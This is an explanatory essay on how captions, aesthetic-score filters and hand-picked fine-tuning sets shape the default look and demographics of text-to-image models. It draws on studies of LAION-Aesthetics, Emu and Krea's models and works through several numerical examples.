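For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. It also relied more on later checks, including a classifier that inspects finished images. The company reports that the filter changes enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. In an early trial, the people in DALL·E 3's images were mostly White, young and female. The looser filters may have contributed to the female majority, but OpenAI changed much else between DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, including the captions.

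### How captions create defaults

A model's defaults depend on the captions as well as the pictures. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 portraits of women, 300 of whom are over 60. The captions for 250 of those 300 include the word "elderly", and no caption mentions the age of a younger woman. That leaves 750 portraits with the bare caption "a woman", and only 50 of them show a woman over 60:

P(over 60 | "a woman") = 50 / 750 = 6.7%

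A model that learns these pairs perfectly will draw a woman over 60 in 6.7% of its responses to "a woman", although women over 60 appear in 30% of the pictures. It can still draw older women when the prompt includes "elderly".

The effect depends on how unevenly the captions mention age. The table keeps the same 1,000 portraits and changes only the captions.

| Captions that mention age | Bare captions left | Women over 60 among them |
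|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30% |
| 250 of 300 older women, no younger women | 750 | 6.7% |
| 250 of 300 older women, 350 of 700 younger women | 400 | 12.5% |
| 250 of 300 older women, 583 of 700 younger women | 167 | 30% |

In the last row, captions mention age for five in six women of either group, and the default matches the pictures again.

Real captions are uneven in this way, at least for sex. Seshadri and colleagues found that 68% of captions for female mechanics stated the person's sex, compared with 30% for male mechanics. If women were a fifth of the mechanics in a collection, they would be only about a tenth of the mechanics whose captions leave sex out. Across 62 occupations, captions for women were more likely to state their sex where women were rarer. The study did not cover age, but people who call a man a "mechanic" and a woman a "female mechanic" may well call a young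 woman a "woman" and an old one an "elderly woman".

### Machine-written captions and short prompts

*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, illustrates poor web captions with a picture of a bathtub captioned with an advertisement for a plumbing shop. The team trained a captioning model to write long descriptions instead, and trained DALL·E 3 on 95% machine-written and 5% original captions. The long caption for the bathtub mentions a "luxurious bathroom" and a "serene and relaxing ambiance", so these captions contain judgements of taste as well as facts. If a captioning model calls polished rooms luxurious and gives plain rooms no adjective, a prompt without adjectives should produce plainer rooms.

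When training captions are long and detailed, few of them resemble short prompts. If every caption gives the person's age, the model has little basis for choosing one when a user types "a woman". Betker and colleagues therefore recommend rewriting short prompts to add detail.

*How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* (Brack, Katakol and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of captions. The team continued training an early Stable Diffusion model several times on the same million images, in the same order, and changed only the text. Long captions made the model follow prompts better, but short prompts produced pictures that resembled one another and often had plain grey backgrounds. The team did not test why, but by the counting argument, the reason may be that a thorough captioner leaves out the background mainly when there is hardly any to describe, so the model learns to pair a missing description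 with a plain background.

Captions of random length gave the best match between prompt and picture and restored some of the variety. The original web captions led to the highest aesthetic scores, even though every set of captions was paired with the same images. Brack and colleagues suggest that when captions describe the images poorly, the model learns more about the general look of the pictures. All the images had already passed an aesthetic filter, so that look was polished.

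Captions also changed the default sex of the people shown. The team generated 100 images for each of 150 occupations. With long or random-length captions, the share of men came close to their share in the training images. With the web captions, which mention men less often, the share stayed closer to the original model's. It did not match the ratio in the web captions either, so the simple counting in the example above explains only part of the result.

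Machine-written captions can add errors too. In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) found more gender bias and more invented details in enriched captions than in standard ones. Models trained on the enriched captions amplified gender bias by 30.9% on average.

Several recent projects mix caption lengths. In *GPIC* (2026), a corpus of 100 million images, 45% of captions are short, 45% medium and 9% long, and the rest are lists of keywords. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing equally often among short, medium and long captions, and using a machine-written caption 80% of the time when an original also exists. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) uses a model to rewrite web captions that fit the picture only moderately well, so that names and other specifics are kept. Short captions bring back bare descriptions and the problem in the worked example,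 but a captioning model now largely determines whose age the text mentions.

### Do models copy their data or exaggerate it?

Researchers disagree about whether generators merely reproduce the imbalances in their training data or make them stronger, which is known as bias amplification. Seshadri and colleagues measured it for occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4. If T is the percentage of women in the training images for an occupation and G the percentage in the generated images, then

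amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

If women make up 25% of an occupation's training images and 10% of its generated ones, those shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so the occupation scores 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average score depended heavily on which training images the team used for the comparison.

| Training images compared with the output | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
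| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not state the person's sex | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Any caption, with the captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

Similar wording matters partly because it affects who is pictured. Some training captions with the word "president" describe heads of companies and sports clubs, whereas the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produces images of heads of state. The 0.68 in the last row is low partly because many captions state the person's sex and the model follows them. For captions that don't state it, the figure was 2.05.

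The study examined models from 2022 and left some amplification unexplained. It supports the view that a generator roughly copies the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt. Even so, someone who types "an engineer" can still get a smaller share of women than the training collection contains.

A larger test by Girrbach and colleagues covered thousands of words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they compared the share of women in LAION-400M with the share in images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A linear fit explained about 64% of the variation between words, so the training data largely predict which words lean male or female. The models could still amplify imbalances, because doubling every imbalance would produce an equally good linear fit.

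Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, avoided the problem of captions by training models without any text. Using the celebrity photographs in CelebA, they compared how often 40 attributes appeared in real and generated faces. Clear-cut attributes such as baldness, glasses and being male shifted by an average of 0.71 percentage points, while graded ones such as "young", "attractive" and "smiling" shifted by 3.25. Part of the larger shift comes from the measurement, because many faces lie close to the line between "young" and "not young" and a slight change in the images moves many of them across it.

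The design of the network also matters, though the evidence conflicts. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) reports that, from the same starting noise, shallow networks generated members of a minority in CelebA where deeper ones generated members of the majority. Zhang and colleagues found larger shifts in their small diffusion model than in their large one, but the large one was wider, not deeper. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) shows that sampling settings alone can strengthen or weaken a bias in a trained model, so training data cannot be the whole explanation.

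Most of these tests concern sex. For attractiveness, Alvero and colleagues compared current generators with StyleGAN2, an older program that draws only faces, and with FFHQ, a collection of face photographs used to train it. StyleGAN2's faces scored higher than the photographs by 0.45 standard deviations on the SCUT scorer and 0.39 on MEBeauty, while current generators scored higher by 1.25 and 0.87. On these two scorers, learning from a face collection produced a much smaller gap than today's generators have. On the CelebA scorer, however, current generators were barely above the photographs and well below StyleGAN2. FFHQ is also a poor stand-in for the data behind current models, which may contain far more glamorous pictures.

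## Aesthetic scores as a filter on training images

Many developers also discard pictures that a scoring model predicts people would not like. The best-documented scoring model is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped choose the training images for the first Stable Diffusion models. LAION published the predictor and its scores for more than a billion web images, so outsiders can trace the origins of its scoring and check which pictures it keeps.

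### From picture to score

Christoph Schuhmann, the German high-school teacher who founded LAION, built the predictor in 2022. It takes a picture's CLIP embedding, which in the version of CLIP he chose is a list of 768 numbers, and turns it into a score on a scale from 1 to 10:

score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈ + b

The e's are the numbers in the embedding. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the scores come close to people's ratings of a set of example images. The network's layers are all linear, so each feature of the embedding has the same weight in every picture. If soft focus raises the score of a portrait, it also raises the score of a photograph of a circuit board, unless CLIP encodes the two kinds of softness differently.

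In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) reports that he also tried more complex networks. Some predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but he kept the linear model because he preferred the look of the pictures it ranked highest.

LAION then scored the 2.37 billion images in its largest collection that had English captions, and released every image above certain thresholds.

| Minimum score | Images kept | Share of the 2.37 billion |
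|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.1% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The team led by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser used the images scoring 5 or higher to train Stable Diffusion V1. Other researchers have often used the much smaller set scoring 6.5 or higher to fine-tune generators and build new datasets.

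How strict a cut-off is depends on how the scores are distributed. An earlier version of the predictor was trained on only a few thousand rated images. LAION judged from samples that images scoring above 5 on that version were the good part of the collection and that the rest were of limited use for training generators. About 43% of the English-captioned images scored above 5 on that version, compared with 25% on the second, so the same cut-off became much stricter.

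### Whose ratings it learned from

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, reconstructed how Schuhmann made the second version. They worked from his blog post, the public code and data, and an unlisted YouTube video they found through an old message on LAION's chat server. Schuhmann had combined three sets of rated images.

| Training set | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
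|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 photographs from a contest site | 210 | Users of the site, DPChallenge |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated images | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images of logos | 1.5 | 18 volunteers |

In the video, Schuhmann says he included each set once because the results looked best to him that way. If every image counted equally, contest photographs made up about 60% of the training material. DPChallenge is an English-language site, and the photographs date from 2012 or earlier, when less than a third of the world's population was online. The predictor's scores therefore depend heavily on what Western hobby photographers admired in one another's work in those years.

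The ratings of generated images reflect the taste of even fewer people. The 50 most active raters gave 87.4% of the ratings, and most images have a rating from only one person. John David Pressman, who collected the set, warned in its documentation that the raters were mostly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts, probably in the United States and Europe, and that their taste would lean towards science, fantasy and the esoteric. The images they rated came from early generators, including Stable Diffusion itself, so opinions about early AI images helped to select the training images for later generators.

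In an early critique, *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, Caldas Vianna pointed out that anyone could join such rating projects, but mainly people already interested in synthetic images knew where to vote. He proposed adding raters from the Global South and people who do not use generators, or even computers.

People who rated the generated images and the logos answered the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Schuhmann's post says the photographs were rated this way too, but they were entered in themed contests, where voters judged how good each photograph was for its theme. Their scores are therefore comparable within a contest but not between contests.

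Suppose the entries in a contest on "fear" average 5.0 and those in a contest on "skyscapes" average 5.8. A photograph of a dark cellar and one of a sunset might both score 6.0, which would put the cellar near the top of the first contest and the sunset near the middle of the second. The predictor is trained to give both photographs the same score. It also learns to give generally lower scores to pictures resembling the "fear" entries, although no voter compared a cellar with a sunset.

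The example is invented, but the AVA paper does report lower scores in contests on negative themes such as fear. This alone may account for some of the predictor's higher scores for pleasant scenes. Subtracting each contest's average before training would remove the effect of the theme, but also any real preference people have for sunsets over cellars. The adjusted scores would still not mean the same thing as the absolute ratings in the other two sets.

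Averaging the votes also loses information. A photograph that half the voters rate 9 and half rate 3 gets the same average as one that everyone rates 6, and Taylor and colleagues note that this hides how voters responded to unconventional work.

### Which captions the top scores favour

To find out what the predictor selects, Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of the images scoring at least 6.5 with those of all 1.2 billion images scoring at least 4.5. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures whether two things occur together more often than chance would predict:

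PMI(word, kept) = log [ P(kept | word) / P(kept) ]

Suppose a filter keeps 1,000 of a million images, or one in a thousand, and 20,000 of the million captions contain the word "dog". By chance, 20 of the dog pictures should survive. If 40 survive, the ratio is 2 and the PMI, with logarithms to base 2, is 1. If exactly 20 survive, the PMI is 0, and if only 10 do, it is −1.

"Woman" or "women" had the highest PMI of the terms for groups of people the team searched for. Images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often than expected by chance. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were overrepresented among the top images, while those mentioning Jews or Muslims were underrepresented. Mentions of Asian or African people did better than mentions of Latino, Caucasian or European people.

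Words with the same PMI can differ widely in how often they appear. "White" and "Latino" (with its variants) both had a PMI of −0.95, but the top set contains 9,617 captions with "white" and 26 with "Latino" or its variants. "Gay" appears in 102 captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in nine and "non-binary" in none. "Woman" and "women" appear in 15,706 captions, more than any other term in the search but only about 2.5% of the set.

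Captions are also a poor guide to who is in the pictures. "White" may describe a horse or a wall, and people rarely mention that someone is white, so the word's low PMI is weak evidence of how the predictor scores white faces. A portrait captioned only with the sitter's name does not count as a picture of a man or a woman.

Some of these patterns could also come from where the pictures were published. Of the 25 most common web domains in the top set, 12 are not among the 25 most common in the larger collection. Most of those 12 are sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px. People on such sites may often title a picture "Portrait of a woman", while a news site would give her name. If so, a scorer that rates pictures from art and photography sites highly would raise the PMI of "woman" even if its scores did not depend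 on whether a picture shows a woman.

Taylor and colleagues interpret the result as a male gaze, a term from art criticism for pictures of women composed to please a male viewer. The counts fit that reading but don't establish it, because they don't cover the women's ages, poses or clothing. Unlike preference models, this scorer tracks something else more strongly than facial attractiveness.

### Why strict thresholds magnify small differences

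A group can be heavily overrepresented in the top set even if its pictures score only slightly higher on average. Suppose two groups are the same size, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations above group A's. The curves overlap almost completely, and a randomly chosen picture from B would outscore one from A only 56% of the time. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold.

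| Share of group A that passes | Share of group B that passes | Ratio | B's share of the pictures kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 25% | 32% | 1.3 | 56% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5% | 0.88% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 0.05% | 0.10% | 2.0 | 67% |

The ratio grows because the share of a bell curve above a threshold shrinks by a larger proportion with each equal step away from the average. In the bottom row, the threshold is 3.29 standard deviations above A's average and 3.09 above B's, and the share of B's pictures above it is twice A's.

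Real scores are close enough to a bell curve for the example to be useful. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025), the paper behind the Re-LAION-Caption 19M dataset, plots the aesthetic scores of 39 million web images and finds a bell curve centred on about 5. LAION's own counts support the same conclusion without assuming a bell curve. Raising the threshold from 6.25 to 6.5 cuts the number of images from 3 million to 625,000. At that rate, a group whose scores are a tenth of a point higher would pass nearly twice as often.

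Two groups with the same average score can also pass at very different rates. If one group's scores are spread 10% more widely, it passes about 2.8 times as often at the strictest threshold in the table. Pictures captioned "woman" may therefore be common among the top-scoring images because they vary more, from product shots to studio portraits, and not because they score higher on average.

About 0.05% of the 1.2 billion images score 6.5 or higher (the bottom row). But about half score at least 5, the threshold used for Stable Diffusion V1, and at that level the same small difference would barely change who appears. The imbalances in the top set are therefore better evidence about models fine-tuned on it than about Stable Diffusion V1. The audit also omits the 49% of English-captioned images that scored below 4.5, so it cannot show whom the first cut removed.

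### Museum pieces and paintings

Art collections are better labeled than web images. Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art and compared the scores across departments, some of which appear below.

| Department | Images | Median score | At least 6 | At least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
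| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

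All the works that scored 6.5 or higher were paintings, photographs or prints by Western or Japanese artists. Taylor and colleagues call this an imperial gaze, meaning that the predictor's scores reflect white Western taste.

The table supports that only in part, because the predictor also gives low scores to objects from Europe. Greek and Roman art has the lowest median, and Islamic art scored 6 or higher more often than European sculpture and decorative arts did. Much of the difference between departments seems to come from whether the images are flat pictures or photographs of vases, statues and tools, as Taylor and colleagues partly acknowledge. The cause makes little difference for a generator trained on the filtered images, since African and Egyptian art disappears from the strictest selection either way.

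The team also scored 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mainly Western and modern art. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of that collection but 73% of the images scoring at least 6.5. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached that score. Neither did any work by Salvador Dalí or Andy Warhol, and only one of Pablo Picasso's 762 did. By contrast, 208 of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard reached it. Both were French painters of city streets.

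Those two painters may account for much of the apparent preference for cityscapes. If all their pictures count as cityscapes, removing them lowers the share of cityscapes that pass from 12% to about 4%, which is close to the share of landscapes that pass.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor mainly measures photorealism, but Impressionist paintings, which are hardly photorealistic, have a median score of 5.89, slightly above the 5.87 for realist ones. The predictor may instead give high scores to recognisable scenes in a traditional style. The scores also don't fit a simple version of the male-gaze reading, since only three of 1,923 nude paintings reached 6.5, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits.

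### Aesthetic scores in recent models

Developers still filter by aesthetic score. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a 2026 survey, describes multi-step filtering that includes aesthetic scoring as standard practice in recent technical reports. Some teams still use LAION's tools. *HiDream-I1* (2025), which presents an openly available generator, describes discarding images that fall below a threshold on a LAION scorer. *AIM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for changing the emotional tone of pictures, uses the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor to help pick the best of eight edited versions.

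Larger developers tend to build their own scorers, using different people's judgments. Tencent's artists defined the criteria for the scorer in the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), based on colour, light and shadow, and composition. *Z-Image* (2025) relies on labels from professional annotators. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a scorer trained on pairwise comparisons, similar to the Elo ratings used in chess. With pairwise comparisons, it doesn't matter whether two raters mean the same thing by a 6, but someone must still decide which pictures to compare and who compares them.

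Some filters use no human ratings of images. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) describes scoring images by how close their embeddings are to those of phrases such as "a beautiful high quality photograph" and "an aesthetically pleasing image with good lighting". The embeddings come from SigLIP 2, a model that compares images and texts much as CLIP does. Such a score depends on which pictures people on the web call beautiful or professional, which probably include a lot of advertising and stock photography.

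*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) uses a general vision-language model to rate images. The model places each image in one of four bands for composition, colour, lighting and artistic expression, and the developers convert its probabilities for the bands into an aesthetic score from 0 to 100. They first remove images with faulty text or a poor match to their prompts, then keep the 70% of the rest with the highest scores. About 45% of the pictures in two photograph collections pass all three filters.

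Many developers now apply the filter late or tighten it in steps. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* introduces an aesthetic filter only in the fifth of its seven rounds, when the training images become larger. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) raises the minimum score from 3.0 to 4.6 as training advances, and later adds the scorer ArtiMuse with cut-offs of 60 and then 65. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) explains that early training should preserve a wide range of subjects, while later training should emphasise visual quality. The model can then learn what a cluttered kitchen looks like but stop drawing one by default, because the last images it trained on passed the strictest filter.

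Comparing pictures only with others of their kind reduces the bias against whole genres. In the final round for Qwen-Image, the developers sort the images into categories and keep the best-looking ones in each, so pictures of bronze statues no longer compete with pictures of sunsets. The filter still compares portraits with each other, so it can continue to favour certain lighting, poses and faces. In the second-to-last round, the developers add photorealistic portraits and pictures of celebrities to improve the model's handling of people.

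HunyuanImage 3.0 first applies a single threshold to all images, then uses separate thresholds for different genres in later training. A genre that the scorer rates too low may have lost many of its pictures by then.

A score can also guide training without removing images. The WeLM-Image team uses it to mix training sets that differ in quality and coverage. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), on a ByteDance generator, describes labelling images by colour, lighting, texture and composition and giving the model these labels as extra input in a later phase of training. In principle, a model trained this way can learn plain and flattering lighting as separate options, but someone still has to choose which it uses when the prompt mentions neither.

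### The case for filtering

Web collections contain huge numbers of blurred thumbnails, banners and badly lit product shots, and they are too large for people to sort by hand. The WeLM-Image team started with about 5 billion images and kept 0.6 billion. One person looking at each of the 5 billion for a second would need almost 160 years. Once an image has a CLIP embedding, a linear scorer can rate it with only 768 multiplications.

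*MONET* (2026), which presents an open dataset, provides some evidence that curating training images helps. Its developers trained the same model twice, once on 104 million random images from their original pool and once on the curated dataset. The model trained on curated data followed prompts better and produced images with higher aesthetic scores. But the curation included other steps, such as removing duplicates, so the experiment doesn't show how much aesthetic filtering contributed. Higher aesthetic scores are also weak evidence that selecting training images by such scores is useful.

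Developers can remove broken or blurred files without an aesthetic scorer. The Qwen-Image team, for example, has separate filters for damaged files, blur, exposure and watermarks. Even these filters can affect the default look, since one that removes very dark pictures probably removes some pictures of dim rooms and night scenes along with the failed exposures.

An aesthetic scorer is most useful for removing pictures that are technically sound but clearly ugly. *Hunyuan-Game* (2025), which describes a system for producing game art, reports that LAION's scorer helps remove poor images but is bad at distinguishing between good ones. The system's developers therefore worked with game designers on a scorer with six dimensions, including colour harmony and composition, and collected 100,000 rated samples for each. This is evidence for setting a low threshold on a general scorer and against using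 the same scorer to pick the top fraction of a per cent. The image-generation company Krea goes further and objects to aesthetic filters because they introduce biases into a model.

Some developers try to get the benefits of aesthetic filtering without narrowing the range of styles. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes using an aesthetic scorer to remove unappealing pictures while keeping a mix of realistic, artistic and design images. A collection with varied styles can still lack variety in the people it shows. For example, its photographs, watercolours and posters might all depict young adults.

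Training one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, as OpenAI did to test its safety filter, would show how far aesthetic filtering shifts the default age, face or room. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* reports a similar comparison for an additional set of heuristic filters, though it measured general quality and not who appears in the pictures. With the extra filters, the model's score for rendering text fell from 0.52 to 0.12, and its images matched the statistics of real ones less closely at all 32 points where the team checked. The team dropped the extra filters and kept the broader collection.

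## Hand-picked images and deliberately opinionated models

Aesthetic filters keep unwanted pictures out of the training data. Many developers also later collect a small set of pictures they want the model to imitate and continue training on those, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It works like base training but may use a few thousand images instead of a billion.

### Why a few thousand images can change the whole look

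A base model can already draw many styles, from phone snapshots to studio portraits. The fine-tuning set changes how often it uses each one. Its output for a prompt is a mixture:

p(image | prompt) = Σ P(style | prompt) · p(image | prompt, style)

The pictures in a hand-picked set show different subjects but have similar light, colour and sharpness, so training pushes the network most consistently towards these shared qualities. Because the same network draws every subject, the new look also spreads to subjects outside the set.

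Choosing a style can change who appears, even if nobody selects for age. Suppose a base model responds to "a woman" with a studio portrait 5% of the time and a snapshot 95% of the time. Women over 60 appear in 10% of its studio portraits and 30% of its snapshots, or 29% of its images overall. If fine-tuning reverses the shares of the two styles but doesn't change the ages within each, women over 60 appear in only 11% of images.

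### Emu and its 2,000 photographs

Meta's generator Emu is the best-known early case. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) started from the idea that a strong base model can already make beautiful pictures but doesn't do so reliably. They trained their model on 1.1 billion images, then fine-tuned it on 2,000 selected ones.

| Step | Who or what selected | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | | Billions |
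| Offensive content, aesthetic score, overlaid text, match with caption | Software | A few hundred million |
| Image size, balance between subjects such as portraits and food, number of likes | Software | 200,000 |
| Removal of medium and low quality | General annotators | 20,000 |
| Choice of the very best | Annotators trained in photographic principles | 2,000 |

Under the guidelines for photographs, annotators had to look for professional composition, light from an angle, vibrant colours, strong contrast and a sense of depth between subject and background. They had to avoid dim or lacklustre light, distracting objects and "less flattering angles". They also had to consider whether a picture was among the best they had ever seen of its subject. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that such criteria are subjective and depend on culture.

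To test the result, the team showed annotators pairs of pictures made from the same prompt and asked which was more appealing. On 1,600 prompts from a standard benchmark, the annotators preferred the fine-tuned model 82.9% of the time and the base model 15.4%. On 2,100 prompts modelled on real users' requests, the split was 91.2% to 7.9%.

A very small number of images produced most of the improvement. The team fine-tuned the model on random subsets of the 2,000 images and compared each version with SDXL, a leading open model at the time.

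| Fine-tuning images | Emu preferred | SDXL preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 73.9% |
| 100 | 60.3% | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 35.0% |
| 2,000 | 67.0% | 30.4% |

The first 100 images account for about five-sixths of the total gain. They were sampled at random from a set that had already passed every round of selection, so the table shows that fine-tuning needs little data when someone has chosen it carefully.

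Training for too long on so few pictures makes a model worse at depicting other subjects. Dai and colleagues therefore stopped after at most 15,000 steps of 64 images, although the training error was still falling. At that limit, each of the 2,000 pictures would have been used about 480 times.

They conclude that fine-tuning did not make the model less general, because its pictures also matched prompts better than before. But a model can match one of their prompts, "a woman in an apron works at a local bar", and still draw a young woman every time, which neither of their measures would detect. The annotators who judged appeal also did not see the prompts, so a beautiful picture could win even when the prompt called for a drab one.

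### FLUX.1 Krea and the "AI look"

By 2025, some developers regarded this kind of polish as a fault. Krea promoted its first image model, Krea 1, as an answer to the "AI look". In its announcement, quoted in Why Try AI's *Hands-on with Krea 1*, the company complained of soft textures, excessive contrast and boring compositions or styles.

On July 31, 2025, Krea (2025) released the weights of a related model, FLUX.1 Krea, and explained its approach in the post *Releasing Open Weights for FLUX.1 Krea*. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a reader's notes on the post, lists the features of the AI look as overly smooth skin, shallow depth of field (a sharp subject against a blurred background), bland compositions, and oversaturated or uniformly bright images.

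Krea attributes the default look partly to how developers test their models. Developers have concentrated on questions with a clear answer, such as whether a model can draw a horse riding an astronaut or a wine glass full to the brim, and paid less attention to style. They also rely on the same few scoring models. Krea found LAION's scorer highly biased towards women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Caption counts by Taylor and colleagues lend some support to the finding about women.

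To get a different look, Krea wanted a base model that nobody had yet tuned for taste. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, supplied one called flux-dev-raw. Krea thinks base training should cover as many kinds of picture as possible, and later training should deliberately narrow that range. Researchers call such narrowing mode collapse (a mode is a cluster of similar pictures) and usually treat it as a defect.

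A model that has already been narrowed in this way is hard to redirect. Suppose 5% of a base model's images are grainy, muted photographs, and fine-tuning multiplies the odds of getting one by 400. Their share would rise to about 95%. If earlier tuning for a glossy look had cut the starting share to 0.01%, the same fine-tuning would raise it to only about 4%.

Sangwu Lee, Krea's lead researcher on the model, said that fewer than a million samples can greatly improve a model's look. Krea used both preference data and pictures to imitate, the best of which its staff picked by hand. As a shortcut, Lee had also tried training a small classifier to tell AI images from others, then rewarding the generator for images the classifier labeled as not AI-made. This worked less well than fine-tuning directly on high-quality realistic images.

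### Does averaging tastes produce a look nobody chose?

Krea also argues that a model tuned to everybody's taste will satisfy nobody. It accepts that large, varied datasets help with anatomy or legible text, where there is a right answer, but it says taste is different. If one user loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, labels from either could train a good model, but a model trained on both sets may please neither user. Krea therefore relied on labellers who shared its artistic direction.

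Invented ratings on a ten-point scale show when the argument holds.

| Look | Fashion fans | Drawing fans | Average, equal groups | Average, 60% fashion fans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion photograph | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Minimalist drawing | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Glossy digital portrait | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

If the two groups are the same size, the glossy portrait has the highest average score although it is nobody's favourite, so a model tuned towards the average would learn to produce it. But if both groups gave the portrait a 5, both alternatives would have higher averages. If 60% of people are fashion fans, the fashion photograph has the highest average, and drawing fans get the majority's taste instead of a compromise.

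The example also assumes that the prompt doesn't mention the medium. Someone who wants a drawing can ask for one, and a preference model takes the prompt into account. Krea's argument is more convincing for things that users rarely specify, such as skin texture or background blur.

Averaging is unlikely to be the only source of the AI look. Emu's final selectors followed a single set of guidelines that called for vivid colour, strong contrast and depth, which is close to what Krea complains about. Emu isn't a clean counterexample, though, because earlier filtering by likes and aesthetic scores had already brought in popular taste. Krea's later *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, provides further evidence. It describes high saturation and texture problems as common in versions of the model from before fine-tuning, when it had not yet learned from any preference labels.

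Comparisons with other models do not settle the matter. The announcement Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated" and reports, without giving figures, that it performed on a par with the closed model FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests. General raters have no particular reason to share Krea's taste, so a tie is compatible with its argument. A better test would tune three copies of the same base model, one on labels from one group, one on labels from another and one on both, then ask members of each group which copy they prefer.

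### Krea 2 and the aim of range

Krea has since retired FLUX.1 Krea from its products. Its next generator, Krea 2, which Krea (2026) dates to June 22, 2026, has a different goal. Lee and colleagues criticise image generators for converging on a few default looks, and want Krea 2 to offer many styles instead of one polished default.

In the talk *Training Krea 2 for creative exploration* (AI Engineer, 2026), Lee showed four pictures that Krea 2 had made from the prompt "burning skull" and four from OpenAI's current model. Krea's skulls varied, while OpenAI's were all orange with similar compositions. This is weak evidence because a competitor chose the example, but Lee's explanation is plausible. Lee argues that large companies want reliable results, and that the safest way to draw a person is to put "the most boring average person that exists" in the centre of the frame. "Average" can hardly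 mean average-looking, since raters in the audit by Alvero and colleagues found GPT Image 2's faces far more attractive than those in photographs of real people.

Krea selects its pretraining data for range. The team removes duplicates, pictures too intricate to learn at low resolution, and pictures that lead to unwanted artifacts, such as borders or flat-coloured backgrounds. It also thins out overrepresented subjects. Another rule covers pictures that captioning models repeatedly describe incompletely. Lee's example is a photograph of a framed painting on a white wall. The captions described the painting but not the wall, so a model trained on many such pairs would show every painting on a white wall.

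Krea introduces aesthetic and quality scores only as the training resolution rises, and uses them to drop extremely poor images, never to make high-scoring ones appear more often. Lee and colleagues argue that a scorer may mark down a blurred photograph even if the blur was an artistic choice. They also see some use for ugly pictures with accurate captions, since a model that has learned what ugliness looks like can later learn to avoid it.

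Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The developers first chose sources with good pictures and a wide range of styles. They sorted the images into nested clusters and sampled from these so that rare subjects stayed in the data. To check whether the collection covered enough subjects, they took the top 90% of English Wikipedia articles, ranked by how other articles link to them, and removed subjects that no picture could show. They then searched their captions for the remaining subjects, about 5 million, and gave priority to images of rare ones. Lee said in the talk that it was unclear how much this helped.

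For supervised fine-tuning, the team again uses small, hand-picked sets, one for each visual domain. It trains a separate version of the model on each set, which keeps the domains apart during training, and then merges the versions into one. Lee and colleagues found that merging brings less and less benefit in later stages because the versions' improvements start to conflict.

Krea 2's preference tuning begins with many machine-made pairs of better and worse pictures. A second round uses only human judgments, all from people at Krea who know the model's strengths and quirks. Reinforcement learning follows, using several reward models. One of them scores general aesthetics and was trained on the same preference data. So although Krea 2 may offer a wide choice of styles, a small group still strongly influences what counts as a good picture in each.

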